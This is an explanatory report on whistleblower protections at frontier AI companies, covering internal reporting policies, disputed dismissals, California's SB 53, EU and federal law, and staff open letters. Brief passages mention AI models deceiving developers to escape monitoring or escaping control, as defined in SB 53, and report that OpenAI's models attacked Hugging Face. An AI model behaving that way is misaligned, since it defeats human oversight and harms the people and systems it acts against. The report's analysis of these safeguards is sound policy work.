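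The Future of Life Institute scored the policies on 29 items, each out of ten. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while none of the others got above 1.0. Meta had scored 2.2 in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Only Google earned any points for letting employees appeal the outcome of an investigation.

These scores are rough. The institute gives zero where it has no information, so a secretive company with a good policy would score badly. It also gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which OpenAI's policy offers. It gave OpenAI full marks for having a separate channel for complaints about executives, but AIWI found no such process in the policy. Companies' survey answers can also overstate protections. OpenAI told the institute that it broadly protects disclosures to outsiders, who in the survey question included accredited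 journalists, but its policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

### What would show that a channel works

To learn what happens to concerns in practice, and not just the process a policy sets out, outsiders need to know how many people use the reporting channel, how many stay anonymous, how long cases take, how often the company acts and how the people who reported fare afterwards. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies zero for tracking such results. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens are among the large companies that publish yearly figures.

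AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, and says Anthropic has informally shared some information about the system's use in a review with METR. This still falls well short of publishing results regularly. Detailed figures could identify people when only a handful have reported, but a company could publish broad categories once a year.

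Even good figures would be easy to misread, because a low number of reports can mean that there are few problems or that people are too frightened to report them. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson found that better-led hospital teams had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their members were more willing to report mistakes. The same caution applies to counts of known retaliation cases. The Future of Life Institute found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which also have some of the weakest published policies.

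The largest study of internal reporting reached a similar conclusion to Edmondson's. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports from American public companies that used systems run by NAVEX, which is also Anthropic's provider. Companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and paid less to settle them. In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, the researchers wrote that an increase of one standard deviation in reporting, a large but not unusual difference between companies, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% less in settlements over three years.

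The reports may have prevented lawsuits by letting managers fix problems early. But good management could also produce the same pattern, since employees who trust their managers report more, and trustworthy managers probably give people fewer reasons to sue. Stubben and Welch could adjust for measurable differences such as company size, but companies weren't randomly assigned to receive more reports. If a company paid its staff for every report, it would get many more reports but might face just as many lawsuits.

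These data are also an imperfect guide to AI safety. Many hotline reports concern ordinary workplace matters such as harassment or theft, and a lawsuit is a poor measure of whether a company released a dangerous model.

An AI company could test its reporting channel more directly. It could open a new channel in randomly chosen departments first, then compare how many serious problems reach senior staff from those departments and from the others. It could also have a trusted employee submit a realistic made-up concern and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can delay a release.

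### Two disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024. The company opened its anonymous Integrity Line only that month, according to the web page introducing its *Raising Concerns Policy*.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo the previous year arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He sent the memo to a couple of board members after what he described as a major security incident, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him rather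 than just warning him because of the memo.

In *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets* (2024), an OpenAI spokeswoman told Cade Metz of the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of the company's security.

Aschenbrenner accepts that he sent a document outside the company. The disagreement is about whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who had done the same but had never written to the board. To answer that, an outsider would need to know what the document contained and how OpenAI had treated others who shared similar material.

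In the second case, Ryan Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy team, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that she had told colleagues she doubted the company could keep such material away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in January, citing sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She told the newspaper the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

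The Future of Life Institute includes the case in its review of companies' reporting culture, but establishes only that the dismissal came after the objection. OpenAI's stated reason has no connection with adult mode, so it would help to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and whether the people who dismissed her had also argued with her about the product. Companies normally keep most of this private to protect the person who complained, so OpenAI's silence about the details would be expected whether or not it treated her fairly.

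### Why retaliation is hard to prove

People who raise concerns also lose their jobs for ordinary reasons, which makes retaliation hard to detect from dismissal figures. If a company dismisses 5% of its staff each year and 100 employees have raised safety concerns, about five of them would lose their jobs anyway. If managers dismiss three more because of their concerns, the total is eight, and each dismissal has only a three-in-eight chance of being retaliation. Even an investigator with all the figures couldn't be sure that any retaliation had occurred, because chance alone would produce eight or more dismissals about 13% of the time.

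A manager can also have more than one reason for punishing an employee who raised a concern. An employee who pushes hard may share a document too widely or lose her temper in a meeting, and the company can then punish her for a real offence that it would have forgiven in somebody else. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. Without some exception like this, nobody who had raised a concern could get a bad review, but a company can also easily use a bad review to disguise retaliation.

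Some employees are punished long after they raise a concern. OpenAI may check on the person who raised it 30 to 45 days after certain misconduct investigations close, but the next decision on that person's pay or promotion could be most of a year away. OpenAI's policy does not include a promise of such a check after a review of a safety concern. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring and gave all nine companies it assessed a zero on this measure.

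An employee can be right about the original problem and still lose a retaliation claim. Victoria Woodall, a senior Google sales employee in Britain, reported a manager whom Google later dismissed for gross misconduct. She then lost her job and accused Google of retaliation, while Google said her redundancy was part of a normal restructuring. The Future of Life Institute notes that an employment tribunal dismissed all three of her claims in 2026. Most disputes never get such a hearing, so the public has only the two sides' statements to judge by.

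Companies could make these disputes easier to settle by reviewing dismissals before they happen, as Millstone did after 1997. If a manager wanted to dismiss someone who had recently raised a concern, a person outside that manager's chain of command would ask for the reasons in writing and check whether the company had treated other staff the same way for similar conduct. The reviewer could still misjudge the case, but the company would have a dated record of the manager's reasons from before anyone had accused it of retaliation.

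## When does whistleblowing outside the company work, and what protects the whistleblower?

An employee whose company does not act on her concern can take it to a regulator, a politician or a journalist. In the United States, her legal protection usually depends on whether she is reporting a breach of the law. This test works for fraud, which is always illegal, but works badly for AI because a company can train or release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

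In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagined an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. They thought it was unclear whether any law would have protected her. The US has no general whistleblower law for private companies, only separate statutes for particular kinds of wrongdoing, and these often don't cover running a risky test.

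### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. OpenAI expected departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though his equity was worth nearly $2 million.

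Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his stake.

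This is one of the clearest cases of an insider changing an AI company's policy by going outside it. Publicity, much more than the law, made OpenAI change the policy. But Piper had documents, the clause was hard to defend in public, and OpenAI lost little by dropping it. A company would resist a demand to delay a profitable release much more strongly.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to promise:

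- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money people had already earned;
- to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and the public, provided they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

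OpenAI had largely granted the first request before the letter appeared. For the second, it could point to its new internal hotline, though this did not connect employees to an independent organisation. It has not accepted the fourth request, and its policy still treats leaks to the media as misconduct. The fourth is also the hardest for any company to grant, because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

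In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's employee agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get permission before speaking to federal regulators and to give up their right to a whistleblower reward. OpenAI said its policy protected such disclosures. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from hindering anyone from contacting the SEC, and a company can break the rule even if nobody can show that a particular employee stayed silent.

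### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

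The law's special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These incidents include deaths caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A safety evaluator would almost certainly qualify, but a sales engineer who came across an alarming email probably would not. The text does not mention contractors.

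A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in the company's share price does not count as damage.

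The other ground for reporting is that the company has broken the part of SB 53 that regulates frontier developers. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the catastrophic threshold, which makes the law look narrower than it is. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report a company for not following its framework without predicting a catastrophe that kills 50 people.

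The employee may go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. This list does not include journalists, outside evaluators, or California's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to accept incident reports from the public.

If the company punishes a whistleblower, she must show that her report was a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other staff into silence. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees.

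Other employees can rely on an older Californian law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) summarises it as protecting employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of the law. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, so section 1102.5 should now protect the sales engineer too if she reports such a breach to a government agency.

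### New York, federal securities law and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. Since 2022, section 740 has protected reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" as well as reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. The RAISE Act will also create new legal duties whose breach they can report.

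Federal securities law protects some AI staff indirectly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may cover employees of listed companies if their disclosure concerns securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. If a company told investors that it tested every model, knowing that it didn't, it might have misled them, and an employee could report the false statement. The danger from an untested model would matter only as far as it affected investors. The Dodd-Frank Act adds double back pay and possible rewards for people who report securities violations to the SEC, and it can also apply to private companies.

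Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, job applicants, former employees and colleagues who help a whistleblower. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and may go straight to a public authority. If they then suffer harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

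European law also makes it easier to report a danger as a breach. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law. The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. Its main weakness is that it works through the national laws of member states, which a researcher dismissed by an American company in San Francisco would probably struggle to use.

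| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for risks of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court order, legal fees, heavy burden of proof on the company |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees generally | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
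| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Shareholder and some other fraud; breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
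| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | Securities violations | SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay; separate rewards |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learned of the breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, authorities; the public in some cases | Interim relief, compensation, presumption of retaliation |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, security lapses, failure to respond to danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

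### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers reports that a company has not dealt properly with a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to people's health and safety or to national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers the bill's most important feature to be that it protects people who report a danger to public safety even if they can't identify a broken law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans.

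The words "substantial and specific danger" come from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 for Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police who had warned that her force had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe. She could point to particular places and consequences. An AI researcher would probably fail this test by saying only that advanced AI could end badly, but would have a much better case if they said that a particular model helped testers plan an attack on a water system.

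The bill separately protects reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. It would cover a report like Leopold Aschenbrenner's disputed memo to OpenAI's board about the company's security, but would not necessarily have protected him for sharing a different document with outside researchers.

It would also stop companies from using contracts, including private arbitration agreements, to take these rights away. The employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

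Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but list several gaps. Their main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee might have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had handled it badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so the company could point to almost any measure it had taken. The objection seems right, because even a company that is already fixing a problem has no good reason to punish the employee who warned about it. There is some reason for the wording, since such a company has arguably done nothing to blow the whistle on.

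The bill would also leave some outside evaluators unprotected. It defines an employer as someone who pays for a person's work, but evaluation groups often test models under unpaid partnerships. If a company cut off such an evaluator's access after a damaging report, the bill would not protect her. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a developer gives access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

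The bill also leaves out breaches of state law, although the states have passed most of the rules written for frontier AI. It does not explicitly address immigration, and an employee on a work visa could lose both her job and her right to stay in the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her keep working legally while the authorities consider her complaint.

Back pay is also a problem because AI companies pay so much in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures suggesting that engineers at Anthropic earn about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If courts counted only the cash half as back pay, doubling it would give a dismissed engineer about what she would have earned, with nothing extra for the retaliation. The critics want the bill to mention equity and add a fine of up to 1% of the company's worldwide revenue for each violation.

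They also want it to protect some disclosures to the public, under conditions similar to those in the European directive. They call a right to go directly to the public unprecedented in the US, but that could be true only of private companies. The law for federal employees protected Chambers's warning even though she had given it to the Washington Post.

### What happened to the bill in 2026

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill did not pass and was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

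*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence bill was still under negotiation at the end of November, when much of the argument over its technology provisions concerned chip exports to China. The protections could therefore still become law as part of that bill. Otherwise, Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and someone will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which need not hurt the bill, since it has Democratic sponsors.

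Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, as saying that it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Californian developers no longer had a state duty to follow their frameworks, employees could lose the easier of SB 53's two grounds. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan has been reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than its own rules, which would reduce this risk.

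### A skipped test

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator works at a large frontier developer that has promised in its published framework to run a ten-day test for biological misuse before every major release. Her manager skips the test because the previous model was poor at biology. She has the empty test log and the release date, but doesn't know what the test would have found. She reports this to California's attorney general, sends a copy of her report to the US Department of Justice, and loses her job a month later.

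Under SB 53 she would probably fail on the first ground, because a missing test is not evidence that the model poses a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths. But she has a strong case on the second, because the company promised the test, the law required it to keep the promise, and she has records showing that it didn't. If the company also claimed publicly to have followed its framework, she may be able to report a second violation.

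The federal bill would probably help her less, even though its danger standard is broader. No federal law required the test, and a breach of California's law would not count under the bill. She would have to argue that she reasonably believed the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger. That might work if the previous model had nearly reached the danger level and the new one was clearly better at biology. In this case the company could answer that it had looked at the earlier result and made a judgment.

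Small changes to the facts can reverse the result.

| Change to the case | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably protected: broken promise in the framework | Probably not protected |
| The framework said only that the company "may" run the test | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |
| The evaluator is an independent contractor | Probably not protected | Covered as a person, but her report probably still fails |
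| The test took place and showed that the model could help someone kill about 20 people; the company broke no rule but ignored the result | Probably not protected | Probably protected |
| She told only a journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

The second row gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The more precisely a company describes its tests, the more skipped tests its employees can safely report. SB 53 limits this a little by making large developers publicly justify any material change to their frameworks, but that doesn't stop a company from writing a vague framework in the first place.

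### What fraud cases show about whistleblowers

No study has yet measured whether whistleblowing makes AI safer, so the best evidence comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with about 13% each for journalists and industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Employees exposed more cases largely because they already had information that outsiders had to find.

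Of the employees who were publicly named after exposing a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. That figure is based on a few dozen people at most, and those who stayed anonymous may have fared better. The study could include only frauds that somebody had discovered, so it doesn't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

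Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such suits are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, against 14% in other industries. But healthcare may differ in other ways, such as having detailed billing records that make fraud easier to prove.

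Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos better isolated the effect of money in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) by using appeals court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country. Where the expected gain grew, people filed more lawsuits. The government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, we would expect the government to have joined a smaller share.

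This system would be hard to copy for AI safety, because a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone leaves no money to recover, as a fraud usually does. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. California could pay whistleblowers a share of its fines, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even 30% of that, the top rate in the SEC's programme, would be $300,000, far less than the stake Kokotajlo risked. A fixed payment from public funds could be larger, but officials would have to decide how much a prevented accident was worth.

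A report can also be true, well documented and legally protected and still change very little. George Galatis took his complaint about the Millstone nuclear plant to a regulator that could keep the plant's reactors shut. SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue for fines but does not explicitly let the attorney general stop a release. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as a large developer, and it is trivial for the biggest companies. A report to the attorney general is therefore likely to work best if the company also fears other consequences, such as bad publicity or a new law.

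### False reports, trade secrets and security

Employers worry that strong protection will encourage mistaken or malicious reports. A wrong report takes up investigators' time, may delay a useful product and can damage the reputations of the people accused. Whistleblower laws usually address this by requiring reasonable belief, which protects honest mistakes but not fabricated claims. The European directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the large rewards in healthcare led to more frivolous lawsuits.

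Employees may make more honest mistakes when reporting AI risks than when reporting fraud, because experts disagree about what an AI test result means. If the attorney general's office receives 200 vague warnings and one good one, it may miss the good one, especially if nobody there can evaluate a model. From 1 January 2027 the office must publish anonymised annual figures on the employee reports it has reviewed, which should show whether it has this problem.

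Companies also have an interest in protecting trade secrets, since a description of how a model was trained could be worth billions to a rival. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing a report on. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity therefore has the same gap, since it doesn't cover reports of dangerous but legal activity. An employee can often avoid this problem by leaving the secret out of her report. The evaluator in the invented case, for example, could prove that her company skipped the test without revealing how the model works.

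Security is the strongest reason to limit who may receive a report. An employee who warns that a model's safeguards against biological misuse are weak may have to explain how to get round them, and the explanation would be dangerous if it leaked. SB 53 allows only officials who need to see companies' own reports on the risks of using models internally to have access to them, but it sets no equally explicit rule for employees' reports. An employee who is unsure whether her concern is serious can first put anonymous questions to independent experts through Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, without giving away confidential information.

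Public disclosure is riskier because nobody can take it back. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information from their proposed right to go public, but much of the dangerous information inside an AI company is proprietary, not classified. A safer rule would protect an employee who tells the public that a danger exists and that the company has ignored it, but not one who also publishes instructions for causing it.

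## Can employees change company policy by organising or resigning?

A company can ignore or dismiss one employee who goes public much more easily than it can several hundred. But employees who privately agree may never act, because each is waiting to see what the others do.

### Why people who agree stay silent

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have acted.

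Granovetter's example was a riot, but it works equally well for a protest at a company. Imagine 100 employees who all want to delay a release. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak up before they will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each number. The person at 0 speaks up, which is enough for the person at 1. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person at 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, the first person would still speak up, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the protest would end with one person.

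The employees want the same thing in both cases, and their average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Yet their manager would see all 100 employees revolt in the first case and only one complain in the second. A manager who hears one complaint therefore can't assume that the other 99 employees are content.

Pay, unsold shares, work visas and the fear of looking foolish can all raise a person's threshold for acting. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, said AI workers had long kept quiet because they were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist", according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. American labour law protects most non-managers who act together over pay and working conditions, but often not those who protest about what their company sells.

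A public letter helps by showing everyone how many people have already signed, but an organiser can do more by collecting signatures in confidence and publishing them only once enough people have signed. In the group where the protest failed, three signatures would be enough. The person at 0 and the two people at 2 would each have two others with them, so all three would agree to appear together. The person at 3 would then join, and everyone else would follow.

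Counting can also backfire, since a letter published with one name on it shows everyone that nobody else would sign. The model is also simpler than any real office, where people can't see everything their colleagues do and care more about some colleagues than others. A signature from the head of research probably influences people more than a stranger's, because it suggests signing is safe.

### Google and Project Maven

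In 2017 Google started working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war. More than 4,000 eventually signed, nearly 5% of a workforce of about 85,000, and about a dozen people resigned.

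Google told its staff in June that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to design AI for weapons, though it said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

The employees had asked for something specific that Pichai could grant by himself. It was also cheap, since Google valued the contract at $9 million, less than 0.01% of its yearly revenue, although leaked emails suggested that executives had hoped for far more later. Many of the objectors could easily have found jobs elsewhere. But other contractors took over the work and the Pentagon expanded the programme, so the staff changed Google's policy without stopping the project.

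Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. By then the company had also become tougher with protesters, dismissing about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

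The Maven protesters won a promise, but management could withdraw it without their agreement. To prevent that in 2025, they would have needed to be as numerous and as hard to replace as they had been in 2018.

### The staff letters on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose and threatened to stop working with the company.

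Employees of two rivals, Google and OpenAI, then published a letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. On 27 February, TechCrunch counted more than 300 signers at Google and over 60 at OpenAI. The signers argued that the department could play the companies off against each other only while staff at each didn't know where the others stood. More than 100 Google employees had also written to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar limits.

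That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Sam Altman said it contained the same two limits, but critics thought the wording left room for surveillance. Within days OpenAI added a more explicit ban on deliberately spying on Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed. On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

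The employees didn't get the united refusal they had asked for, and the department later labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI did make a real change to its wording, but customers were also angry and some were cancelling their ChatGPT subscriptions, so we can only infer how much the staff contributed to that change.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest of these cross-company letters, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came out in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The letter warned that automated research could push AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that research.

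The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thought this was why so many people could sign, since they only had to agree that a way of slowing down might be needed one day. Some still had doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to the same article.

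Executives signed the letter too, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their signatures made signing safer for junior staff, but they also mean the letter isn't evidence that employees overcame resistance from management. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

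A copy of the list saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 (24%) of them anonymous. Six of the 13 people who signed the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter withheld their names. Its signatories were making demands of their employers, so a larger share of them may have felt at risk, though 13 people are too few for a firm comparison. An anonymous signature still adds to the count that other people see, which is what matters in Granovetter's model.

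Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed, or about 4% overall. These shares are rough because he took the staff numbers from LinkedIn. Google's is probably too high, because some of its signers work outside the AI teams.

About the same share of employees had signed the Maven letter, so turnout can't explain why Google's staff got most of what they wanted within months. They had asked their own employer for something it could do immediately, whereas the 2026 signers wanted governments to build something that does not exist, and threatened no action if nobody did.

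John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, saw a different benefit. He signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it. A researcher who had thought she was the only worried person on her team could now look for her colleagues' names among the signatories.

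### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

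Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he still thought its efforts were sincere. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview.

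Of his two employers, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but thought they had to build the technology anyway because nobody else would do it responsibly. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down together, since the Hugging Face attack had made this easier. He urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces his posts in Turkish.

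The posts drew more than 100 million views, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026). Inside Anthropic, one employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than humans acts as humans intend.

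Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind spoke out the same week. All three, like Coxon, are on the July list, so his resignation probably changed how bluntly they spoke more than what they believed. In Granovetter's terms, people close to their thresholds for acting saw someone else act. But Coxon was not the only cause. A few hours before his post, Aidan Clark, a research vice-president at OpenAI, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

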